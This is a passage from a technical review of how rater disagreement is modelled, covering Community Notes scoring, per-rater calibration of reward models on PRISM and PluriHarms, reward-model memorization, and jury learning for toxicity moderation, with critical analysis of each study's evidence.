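The dimension's meaning is less clear. They interpret the second axis in their main fit as trust in institutions, because notes on these two subjects lie furthest along it, but they did not measure trust directly. The second dimension from the transfer test correlated only weakly with that axis, and equally weakly with the left-right axis. The positions also depend heavily on the busiest 10% of raters, who supply 61.5% of the ratings.

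Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. This does not prove that X wrongly hides the others. Their intercepts are also low in the two-factor model, so adding a factor without changing the rule would not publish them. X would have to decide whether to require agreement on both axes, which would make the rule stricter, or accept it on either, which would make it looser.

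### Published notes that disappear

X keeps updating a note's score after publication. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that became public between December 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics, and less likely if it was about science or the economy.

Some of this would happen even if nobody's behavior changed. A note appears once its estimated intercept reaches the threshold, and some notes reach it because their first few ratings happen to be favorable. Later ratings tend to lower those estimates.

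But raters' behavior did change when a note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more positive, while those with dissimilar records became more negative. Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that dissimilar raters gave after publication. This raised the scores of the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because of poor quality.

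The rerun is weak evidence for that conclusion. Leaving out people who mostly object will raise a note's score whether their objections are biased or sound, and the rule is supposed to count objections from people unlike the author. Dissimilar raters also objected to notes that cited high-quality websites, which is better evidence of bias, although a note can misuse a good source. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

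Organized rating campaigns do occur. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a post's claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The account that made the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The timing suggests that the campaign had an effect, but it does not show how many subscribers voted or whether their votes decided the outcome.

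### Pressure on minority raters

Raters became less divided during 2022, and researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Bertani and colleagues found that raters' estimated viewpoints were less clearly split into two camps after the February switch to the factor model, even among people active both before and after it. The share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%, but negative interactions followed partisan lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new rule encouraged people to judge notes beyond their usual ideological boundaries.

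*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes conformity as a less flattering explanation. In September 2022, the platform introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score to write notes. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

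Alimohammadi and colleagues model a conforming rater this way:

submitted rating = ρ × private judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

If ρ is 0.6, someone who privately rates a note 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.8 submits 0.44. Recruiting more raters does not cancel this error, because everyone moves toward the same expected verdict. The error is especially harmful when scores are based on agreement across viewpoints, since the model would count a minority rater's guess about the majority as real support from the other side.

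The evidence suggests conformity but doesn't establish it. In the monthly estimates by Bertani and colleagues, polarization was falling from March, six months before Rating Impact existed, although the correlation for the 1,202 raters was fairly stable until October. The platform also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. Ratings would also have depended less on viewpoint if people had started judging notes on their merits.

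As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well, whether or not they agree with the final verdicts. They fit the model once, calculate the variance of each rater's prediction errors, and refit it with each rater weighted by the inverse of that variance. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the median error of predictions one week ahead by 28% and the mean error by 6%. These results show that the model predicts ratings better, not that it identifies accurate notes better. The method can also give more weight to partisans who always vote with their side, because their ratings are easy to predict.

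## PRISM: calibrating a reward model to each rater

Community Notes estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint to remove their effects from the single verdict it publishes on each note. A developer can also use such estimates to predict the score a particular person would give. This requires many scores from each person, with each score linked to its rater, which the PRISM dataset provides.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. Participants filled in a survey, and roughly 1,400 of them then held about six conversations each on topics they chose. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their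 earlier scores. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn. The dataset has 68,371 scored replies, almost 50 for each person who had conversations, and every score carries the rater's pseudonymous identifier.

Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to rankings because scores show how strongly someone prefers a reply, but they acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people. Comparison is even harder in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely scored the same reply. An analyst needs a common measure of quality to tell a lenient rater from one who asked questions that the models answer well.

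### Fitting a line for each rater

In a workshop paper, Raj describes PEBS, a method that uses a reward model as the common measure. Raj first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on 21,474 pairs of replies judged by 1,113 PRISM participants, ignoring who made each choice. On pairs judged by 278 other participants, this pooled model picked the preferred reply 64% of the time.

He then estimated a slope and offset for each of the 1,394 people with at least six ratings by fitting a least-squares line between the model's reward and the person's scores.

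The last step is partial pooling, which pulls each slope and offset toward the population average. Raj estimates that the true offsets have a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With these values, a person's own offset gets a weight of 0.56 if she has six ratings and 0.91 if she has 49. Someone who scores replies 20 points above expectation would therefore get a personal offset of 11 points with six ratings and 18 with 49.

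Raj tested the result by repeatedly fitting the lines on four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from one line for all |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% better |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% better |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each person. Shrinkage adds only 0.4 points, because the average participant has enough ratings for a fairly reliable fit. It matters more for people with few ratings. Without shrinkage, separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while shrunken lines beat it with as few as five. With about three ratings, even the shrunken lines do worse than the common one.

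### Where the gain comes from

Shrinking the offsets alone, with one slope for everyone, reduces the error by 7.46%, or 87% of the full gain. Shrinking the slopes alone reduces it by 0.74%. The gain from the offsets appears even when Raj shuffles the rewards so that they carry no information about the replies. PEBS's improvement therefore comes mainly from estimating how high each person usually scores, which can be done from their average score without a reward model.

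Even that average may not be a stable trait. A random split puts replies from the same conversation into both the fitting and test data, so an offset can absorb anything unusual about that conversation, such as a topic on which every model did badly. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%, and the gain from offsets alone fell from 7.46% to 4.70%. About a third of the original gain depended on fitting to other ratings from the same conversation. P-GenRM, a method that groups people around learned prototypes, reached 8.13% on this stricter test.

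Calibration raised the error for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28%. Raj warns that the strong shrinkage for people with few ratings could hurt underrepresented populations if they supply fewer ratings. He recommends checking results for minority raters where unusual judgments matter. Using one line for everyone would not protect them, however, because it ignores all differences between raters.

### The order of replies stays the same

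A positive slope preserves the order of replies, so PEBS cannot improve predictions of which reply a rater prefers. Suppose the reward model gives reply A 0.8 and reply B 0.2. A rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 60 would score them 68 and 62, and one with a slope of 25 and an offset of 40 would score them 60 and 45, so both prefer A. Only one of the 1,394 shrunken slopes was negative, at −0.33, and the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% with and without personal calibration. This is higher than the 64% for new participants, probably because the reward model had trained on most of these people's choices.

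PRISM participants disagree about which reply is better, and a calibrated model misses those disagreements. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different replies within some clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" Among their American participants, the most frequently chosen model had only a 45% chance of winning an opening turn.

Raj also used calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on those labels. Accuracy on unseen participants rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and 12.9 with another. Calibration is unlikely to be the cause. The same rater scored both replies in each PRISM pair, so the calibrated reward picks the same winner as the original one, except perhaps for the rater with the negative slope. Relabeling with uncalibrated rewards should have produced nearly the same training data.

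Raj argues that calibration still matters for training because the algorithms use the size of the reward as well as the order of replies. In the standard objective that Liu and colleagues set out, a model maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Adding a rater's offset changes the reward of every reply to her prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying the reward by her slope has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that slope. Raj reports that training on uncalibrated rewards collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on calibrated rewards did not. A useful control would keep the uncalibrated reward and adjust only the penalty.

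Calibration is more clearly useful when the score itself matters. For example, a chatbot might rewrite any reply the user would probably score below 50. Which replies it should rewrite depends on whether that user gives 50 to a poor reply or a decent one.

### The log-likelihood result

Raj does report one gain on pairs, in log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to the choices people made and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. PEBS reduced the average penalty per pair by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets on hard pairs.

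Slopes can be the direct cause, but offsets cannot, because offsets cancel when one person judges both replies. Suppose reply A's reward is 0.5 higher than reply B's and the common slope is 10 points. The scores then differ by 5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 99.3% chance of being chosen. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 5.0. With a personal slope of 6, A's chance falls to 95.3% and the penalty for picking B falls to 3.0. If the rater picks A, the smaller slope raises the penalty only from 0.01 to 0.05. Flatter slopes for some raters could improve the average by reducing the penalty on a few surprising choices, while leaving the typical pair almost unchanged, as Raj observed.

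Unusual offsets may still identify the raters who benefit. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has a high offset, a person who scores nearly everything close to 1 has a low offset, and neither has much room for a steep slope. This pattern is consistent with the correlation of 0.09 that Raj reports between slopes and offsets, since flat slopes at both extremes would produce a correlation near zero.

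The baseline also makes the gain hard to interpret. Its common slope was fitted to scores, and the best slope for predicting choices may be quite different. A single slope fitted to the choices might produce much of the 5.7% gain without any information about individuals.

### Whether demographics can replace the offsets

Raj tested whether raters' age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted their slopes or offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only gender predicted the offset, explaining 1.8% of the variance (eta-squared = 0.018), and none of the six predicted the slope. For two gender groups of equal size, 1.8% would correspond to a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of about 11 points among individuals.

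The sample is large enough to make the null results informative. With 1,394 raters and a correction for 12 tests, a two-group difference that explained 1% of the variance would have about an 80% chance of reaching significance. The result for politics is less clear, because Kirk and colleagues do not list political orientation among their demographic questions, and the source of Raj's variable is uncertain. The test covers only general leniency and use of the scale, so groups could still disagree about particular topics or kinds of reply.

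### Replication on harm ratings

Raj repeated the analysis on PluriHarms, where leniency is easier to measure because every rater scored all the items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters judged users' requests without chatbot replies. A language model had written variants of existing test prompts at 11 levels of harm, and an algorithm selected mainly borderline ones.

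On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, close to the PRISM result. Shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse than the common line, and only shrinking both helped. The offset-only result is puzzling, because when everyone rates the same items, learning a person's average from more than 100 ratings should reduce the error if people differ in severity. One possible explanation is that the offset-only version took each person's offset from a line with a personal slope, then used it with the common slope, which did not match.

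Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed the traits to interact. The second figure comes from a model with 24 predictors and only 100 people, and 24 arbitrary predictors would explain about a quarter of the variance between 100 people by chance. Their tests also overstate significance, because the model has an intercept for each prompt but none for each rater.

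A rater's own past judgments were more useful. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the panel's mean ratings and 26.3 with no ratings. They conclude that the examples reveal how each person weighs different harms. Some of the gain could come from how severe each rater is overall, and correcting only each rater's average would show how much.

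PEBS does not work for every kind of feedback. Raj derived a formula that forecasts its gain from a small pilot, and on four datasets of continuous ratings the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. On MultiPref, where people express preferences between replies on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption that rater effects and noise are normally distributed.

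### The failures on Llama-family models

In another set of experiments, PEBS increased the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, both of which have Llama-style architectures. These experiments used HelpSteer2, which scores replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but does not identify its annotators. Raj treated these five qualities, rather than individual people, as the "raters" and trained the reward models to predict coherence.

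Both failing models produced coherence scores in a very narrow range, which makes a slope hard to estimate. When Raj trained them on verbosity instead, calibration reduced the coherence error by about 43% but increased the verbosity error. Shrinkage is also unreliable here because the method estimates the variance among raters from only five raters.

These failures are weak evidence about whether PEBS works for people. With human raters, it reduced the error on both PRISM and PluriHarms for all three reward models that Raj tried, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B. But the failures do show that a developer should check the spread of a reward model's outputs before fitting lines to them.

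### Consistency and reliability

Other per-rater models use choices instead of scores and describe how reliably a person picks the better reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the rater's slope in the Bradley-Terry model a "rationality coefficient", β, which is near zero for someone who chooses almost at random. Choices alone cannot determine the size of β, because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all predictions unchanged. If raters share one reward function, an analyst can still estimate the ratios between their β values and set the average β to 1.

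Errors in β can distort the reward model. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), overestimating β is especially harmful because the learner then treats careless choices as strong evidence about what people want. In simulations and a user study, estimating β from the data avoided this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with context and alternates between updating β and updating the reward. It also calculates confidence bounds for the rewards, so a system choosing among replies can prefer one whose reward is reliably high over one with a higher but uncertain estimate.

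In rating data, a rater with a small slope can still be consistent. Someone who scores every reply between 60 and 70, for example, may rank replies very consistently within that range. If an analyst used this rater's PEBS slope as β, the rater would look almost random.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a different parameter, q, the probability that a rater makes an informed judgment instead of flipping a coin. The table compares the three parameters when A's reward exceeds B's by d.

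| Parameter | Chance of choosing A | Effect of a very large d |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | σ(d) | approaches 100% |
| Consistency β | σ(β × d) | approaches 100% if β is positive |
| Reliability q | q × σ(d) + (1 − q)/2 | approaches (1 + q)/2 |

A β of 0.57 and a q of 0.6 both give a 64% chance of choosing A when d is 1. When d is 4, the same β gives 91% and the same q gives 79%. Low consistency (β) mostly affects close calls, while low reliability (q) also produces mistakes on obvious ones, which is more plausible for someone who clicks without reading.

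Aczel and colleagues estimate q by repeating two steps. They first calculate the probability that each choice was informed, given the current scores, and then use those probabilities as weights to update the raters' q values and the items' scores. If q is 0.8 and the model gives an informed rater a 90% chance of choosing A, a vote for A has a weight of 0.88 and a vote for B 0.44.

This works well if everyone who disagrees is careless, but it discounts people with different tastes. A rater who always prefers the replies that others reject would get a q near zero, and the model would ignore her choices even though they are consistent. Aczel and colleagues report that their method produces more robust rankings than models that don't account for rater quality. The paper discloses that two of its three authors worked for Mabyduck, a company whose services include this kind of ranking and rater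 evaluation, and that Mabyduck paid for one of the datasets.

### What the pooled reward model memorizes

PEBS leaves the pooled reward model as it is, so any quirks that the model has learned from its raters stay in place. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such quirks in models trained on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with about 770 users in the part they used. They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving out a different selection of users each time, so that 20 of the models saw any given pair and five did not. The measure of memorization for a pair is

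average probability of the human's choice with the pair in training − the same average without it

They then used features of the replies, conversations and users to predict this difference. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two replies. The reward models learned to favor the style of generally popular models and memorized the cases in which a rater preferred a less popular one. A reward model is therefore likely to fit a rater's unusual preference as a set of exceptions.

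Facts about the users predicted memorization only modestly in PRISM but were the second most important group of features in Community Alignment. The main reason was that the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second recruitment wave meant to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found that they did not differ from other users in English proficiency or topics. The researchers conclude that the models memorized their level of education through their prompts and choices, since the training data did not state it.

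An equally good explanation is that these users' choices were more individual or noisier. Each reward model trained on about 80% of users, presumably including most of the second wave. If people with less schooling shared a distinct taste, a model could have learned it from the training users and applied it to the others. Learning noise or purely personal preferences, by contrast, improves predictions only for pairs the model has already seen. Repeat ratings from both waves would help distinguish these explanations.

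The reward models also memorized pairs with large differences in users' scores, and in PRISM those differences were part of the training objective. If a developer uses the differences without adjustment, raters who spread their scores widely influence the model more than raters who keep their scores close together. Dividing each difference by the rater's slope before training would reduce this imbalance, but calibrating the model after training cannot.

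## Jury learning: predicting each rater and choosing whose votes count

Calibrating a reward model to each rater gives a different score for each person, but a website that must keep or remove a comment needs one decision for everybody. Developers usually get one by training a classifier on the majority vote or average of a few raters' labels, so the largest group of raters tends to decide. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a model first predicts how every rater in the dataset would label a new comment. The system's operator then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system bases its decision on the predicted labels of raters who fit that description. The operator can change the jury at any time without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

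Gordon and colleagues demonstrated the method on the dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). For that dataset, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each person rated at least 20 comments, and each comment has about five ratings. Raters also reported their gender, race, age, education, politics and religion, and whether they were parents. If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary posts, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled the kinds of comments that had divided raters in a pilot study.

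### From a comment and a rater to a predicted rating

The model uses BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, to convert the comment's text into one vector. It represents each rater with an annotator embedding, a vector of 32 numbers that starts out random, and each demographic category with a similar vector. Training adjusts the vectors and the network's other weights to reduce the squared error between predicted and known ratings. Raters who react alike to similar comments tend to end up with similar embeddings, although the individual numbers have no assigned meaning.

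The rater's factor in Community Notes is an annotator embedding with a single number. That system learns each note's factor from ratings, so it cannot estimate the factor of a note that nobody has rated. Jury learning computes a comment's vector from its text, so it can predict ratings of a comment that no rater has seen. The model learns group vectors from the ratings of all members of a group, which helps when one person has rated few comments, and the annotator embedding captures how that person differs from their groups.

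The program joins these vectors into one long vector, x₀, and passes it through a "cross network". Each layer of this network computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the program learns W and b. Multiplication allows the shift for a rater or group to depend on the comment instead of staying constant. For example, if one entry is high for comments about religion and another is high for devout raters, their product can raise the prediction only when a devout rater judges a comment about religion. This is a rater-item interaction, or a group-item interaction if the second entry comes from a group vector.

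*Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced an earlier version of this design and explains that each additional layer allows products of more inputs. Gordon and colleagues use three layers, so a product can combine four inputs, such as a comment's subject and the rater's race, gender and politics. An ordinary "deep" network learns patterns that such products don't capture, and a final layer combines the two networks' outputs into one predicted rating.

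Gordon and colleagues first adapted BERTweet to a separate toxicity dataset. They then trained the whole model for two passes through the ratings. Language models of this kind soon start to memorize their training data, so the team then froze BERTweet and trained the remaining parts for eight more passes.

### Drawing the juries

To judge a comment, the program fills each jury seat with a randomly chosen rater who fits the operator's description of that seat, then averages the jurors' predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median of the averages. In the toxicity experiments, a comment is labeled toxic if the median is 1 or more. For yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote instead of an average.

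Suppose a comment mocks churchgoers, and the model makes the predictions below for two groups of raters. The numbers are invented, and each stands for a tenth of its group.

| Importance of religion to the rater | Predicted ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3 | 1.5 |
| Not important | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 |

Two forums use the same predicted ratings but divide the 12 jury seats differently. One gives three seats to the first group and nine to the second, so its juries average (3 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.6)/12 = 0.825 and the comment is acceptable. The other gives eight seats to the first group and four to the second, so its juries average (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.6)/12 = 1.2 and the same comment is toxic.

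Verdicts vary between juries because jurors are drawn at random. About 21% of the first forum's juries would call the comment toxic, compared with about 84% of the second forum's. The system shows this share to the operator as a measure of uncertainty, but it reflects only the uncertainty from drawing jurors. If the model underestimated every religious rater's reaction, the operator could not tell from the share.

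The software also finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. In the first forum, the religious group would need six seats instead of three. The jury's composition can depend on the comment. In one example, Gordon and colleagues keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". The seats work like the weights in post-stratification, except that the operator chooses them instead of taking them from a census.

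### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments left out of training. They compared it with a BERTweet classifier that makes one prediction per comment for all raters. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Raters | Aggregate model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
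| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The aggregate model's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, while jury learning's error was 5% higher. Modeling raters individually therefore helped Black raters most.

Most of the overall improvement came from information about individual annotators. When Gordon and colleagues removed the annotator embedding but kept the group vectors, the error was 0.81, so group membership accounts for 0.09 points of the improvement and the individual annotator for another 0.20. They did not report the reverse test, with the annotator embedding but no group vectors, which would show whether groups add anything once the model has learned about the individual. Later studies disagree on whether they do. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic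 Representations* (2026), for example, finds that combinations of demographic traits help.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the 0.20 comes from general leniency, which accounted for most of the gain from calibration on PRISM. If groups differed only in leniency, changing the jury's composition would have the same effect as changing the threshold. For example, if religious raters scored every comment 0.9 points higher than others, giving them five more seats would raise every jury average by 0.375, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.625. The jury's composition can change which comments rank as worst only if groups react differently to particular comments.

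Kumar and colleagues had already found a larger benefit from individual information with a simpler method. They used scores from Google's Perspective model and set a separate cutoff for each person, so that the filter would hide any comment scoring above that person's cutoff. Average accuracy rose from 37% with one cutoff for everyone to 68%, whereas cutoffs for demographic groups reached at most 44%. But the shared cutoff was a very weak baseline. Its reported precision of 35% and accuracy of 37% imply that it flagged nearly everything, and that a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, only slightly less often than the personal cutoffs.

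Accuracy for whole juries matters more than accuracy for individuals, since the system acts on the jury's average. No comment had 12 ratings, so Gordon and colleagues used 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten raters as its jury. Jury learning's predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the aggregate model.

If the errors for individual jurors were independent, averaging ten of them should reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The larger error of 0.27 suggests that the model often makes the same mistake for several jurors at once, perhaps because it misreads the comment. If the errors are roughly normal, their correlation is about 0.1, and the prediction for even a very large jury would be off by about 0.2 points, enough to change the decision on many borderline comments.

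### The study with moderators

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to each design a 12-seat jury for a hypothetical social network. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and allocated the seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers 16 juries because it excludes those of two moderators who used "Other" to mean "anyone".

Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-White people on their juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, where 74% of the raters of a typical comment were White, so about three-quarters of the jury seats went to people who were not White. The share of non-binary people was 31.5 times that in the dataset. Only about 1% of the dataset's raters are non-binary, so roughly 170 people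 would supply perhaps a quarter to a third of all votes. On average, Gordon and colleagues had to drop 4% of the juror descriptions because too few raters matched them.

For people who matched the moderators' descriptions, jury learning had an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the aggregate model. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the aggregate model's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. Most of the changes were probably on contested comments, since pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decision changed and 37.2% of the time about the others.

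Gordon and colleagues attribute the changed decisions to the juries' greater diversity, but their comparison can't establish this because it changes the model as well as the jury's composition. In the test with ten raters per comment, jury learning and the aggregate model had different errors even though the jurors were the same people, so their predictions would sometimes fall on opposite sides of the threshold whatever the jury's composition. A better control would run jury learning with seats allocated in the same proportions as the dataset.

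Jury composition may have had only a modest effect because the moderators could choose jurors only by traits that barely predict average severity in these data. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals, in the odds of calling a random comment toxic. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied the odds by only 1.13. The odds rose more for LGBTQ+ raters (a factor of 1.64) and people who considered religion very important (1.84), but the moderators could not allocate seats by either trait. Race, gender and politics could still matter if the groups react differently to particular comments.

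### Jurors who have not read the comment

Jury learning counts predicted votes from people who have never seen the comment. Gordon and colleagues accept that no model can imitate its raters perfectly and that misrepresenting minority views could do substantial harm. They recommend measuring errors separately for each group and involving the people concerned in audits. Taking the median of 100 juries reduces the effect of a few bad predictions, but they acknowledge that it does little about errors that affect the predictions for most jurors.

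Predictions for groups may be more reliable than predictions for individuals. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) uses a model of the same kind to predict whether particular people would remove a comment. Given a random decision to remove and a random decision to keep, the model assigns a higher probability of removal to the actual removal 84% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that uses only the text. Its predicted removal rates for whole groups, however, are within about one percentage point of the real ones. An accurate average rate does not guarantee accuracy on each comment, because the model could overestimate removal for some comments and underestimate it for others.

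The jurors' opinions also stay fixed at the time of the survey. Kumar and colleagues collected their comments between December 2019 and August 2020, so their raters never rated slurs coined later. An operator could check for changes by regularly asking real members of the chosen groups to rate a sample of new comments. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) advise against ever replacing diverse human judgments with ratings that language models generate in the role of a demographic group, because simulated ratings can stereotype the group or oversimplify its views. The same concern applies to predicted jurors.

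### Differences within groups

Reserving jury seats for a group can suggest that its members all think alike. Gordon and colleagues discuss this problem as the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from the average of their group. To address it, they model each individual rather than treating each group as a single voter. The interface shows where each juror falls among the other members of her group and how often a different draw of jurors would have changed the decision. They concede that the final decision can still hide disagreement within a group.

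That concession matters because differences within a group hardly affect the decision when juries average their ratings. In the churchgoer example, the religious raters' predictions run from 0 to 3. If all of them were 1.5, each forum would reach the same decision, and only the share of juries on each side would change. The median of many jury averages is close to the average of the group means, weighted by seats. Individual modeling therefore gives the operator more information, but the decision depends mostly on how well the model predicts group averages. Differences within groups matter more with majority votes, because the result depends on how many members are on each side of the threshold.

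### Twenty ratings per juror

A rater with 20 ratings would have had about 19 of them in the training data, fewer than the 32 numbers in her embedding. The model can make up for the missing data only by using data from raters who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues recognize that relying too much on similar raters could erase unusual or intersectional views. They respond that the model's errors are similar for large and small groups. But these errors are averages over all comments, so a model could predict Black raters well on ordinary insults and badly on the few comments about race for which an operator would most want their opinion.

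Jury learning also depends on having earlier ratings from the jurors. Xu and colleagues tested their own version on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse at predicting individual ratings on Kumar and colleagues' data. In their split of that dataset, only 40% of raters appeared in both the training and test sets, compared with 85% to 92% for the other four datasets. This may explain the poor result, because a model can't learn an embedding for someone with no ratings in the training set. An operator who draws jurors only from the training data avoids this problem but can't add new people without first collecting their ratings.

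### Who chooses the jury

Whoever sets the jury's composition can decide the outcome for any comment on which groups disagree. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could leave out a relevant group or pick racist jurors, and that a company could blame the jury for its own moderation decisions. They claim that the procedure makes the choice explicit, but not that its results are fair. They want companies to publish their juries' compositions, let outsiders try other compositions, and remain accountable for the decisions. They compare this to a rule in American courts that lets a party challenge the removal of a juror on impermissible grounds.

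Publishing the jury's composition lets people criticize the group weights, which stay hidden in an ordinary classifier. However, jury learning also lets an operator easily try many juries and keep the one whose decisions are most convenient, and the search for the smallest change that reverses a decision makes this even easier. People could not tell from the published composition that the operator had done this. To rule it out, the operator would have to commit to a composition, and to any rules for changing it by topic, before seeing the decisions it produces.

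## Do demographics help predict an individual's rating?

The jury learning experiments left open whether demographics improve predictions when a model already has ratings from the individual rater. Later studies have tested this, as well as the harder case where the model has a person's demographics but none of their ratings.

### Modeling raters without demographics

Early neural models of rater disagreement used no demographics. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) gave each rater a separate output layer, called a head. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this treats each rater as a task. A shared network converts the text into a vector, and each head uses that vector to predict one rater's label. Each rating updates only the shared network and the head of the rater who gave it. The number of heads grows with the number of raters, and a new rater has no head until the model trains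 on their ratings.

Deng and colleagues (2023) instead used two embeddings, one for the rater and one for that rater's annotation patterns. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Demographics* that these embeddings gave no advantage over the text alone for raters the model had not seen.

Orlikowski had already tested whether demographics help in a 2023 paper with Röttger, Cimiano and Hovy. They added layers for specific demographic groups to a shared text encoder, but this predicted ratings no better than using rater identifiers. They interpreted the result as a case of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of judging individuals by their group's average.

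### Group averages and individual errors

The variance components from the first section's worked example show why the fallacy matters for prediction. The two groups' averages are 0.4 points apart, but their distributions overlap heavily. A model that predicts each text's average rating perfectly but has no information about the rater would still have an error variance of 0.55, with 0.04 from the group, 0.16 from the rater and 0.35 from interaction and noise. Its typical error would be 0.74 points.

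| What the model knows | Typical error for one rating | Error in a group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Text and the rater's group | 0.71 | 0 |
| Text and the rater's own leniency | 0.59 | 0 |

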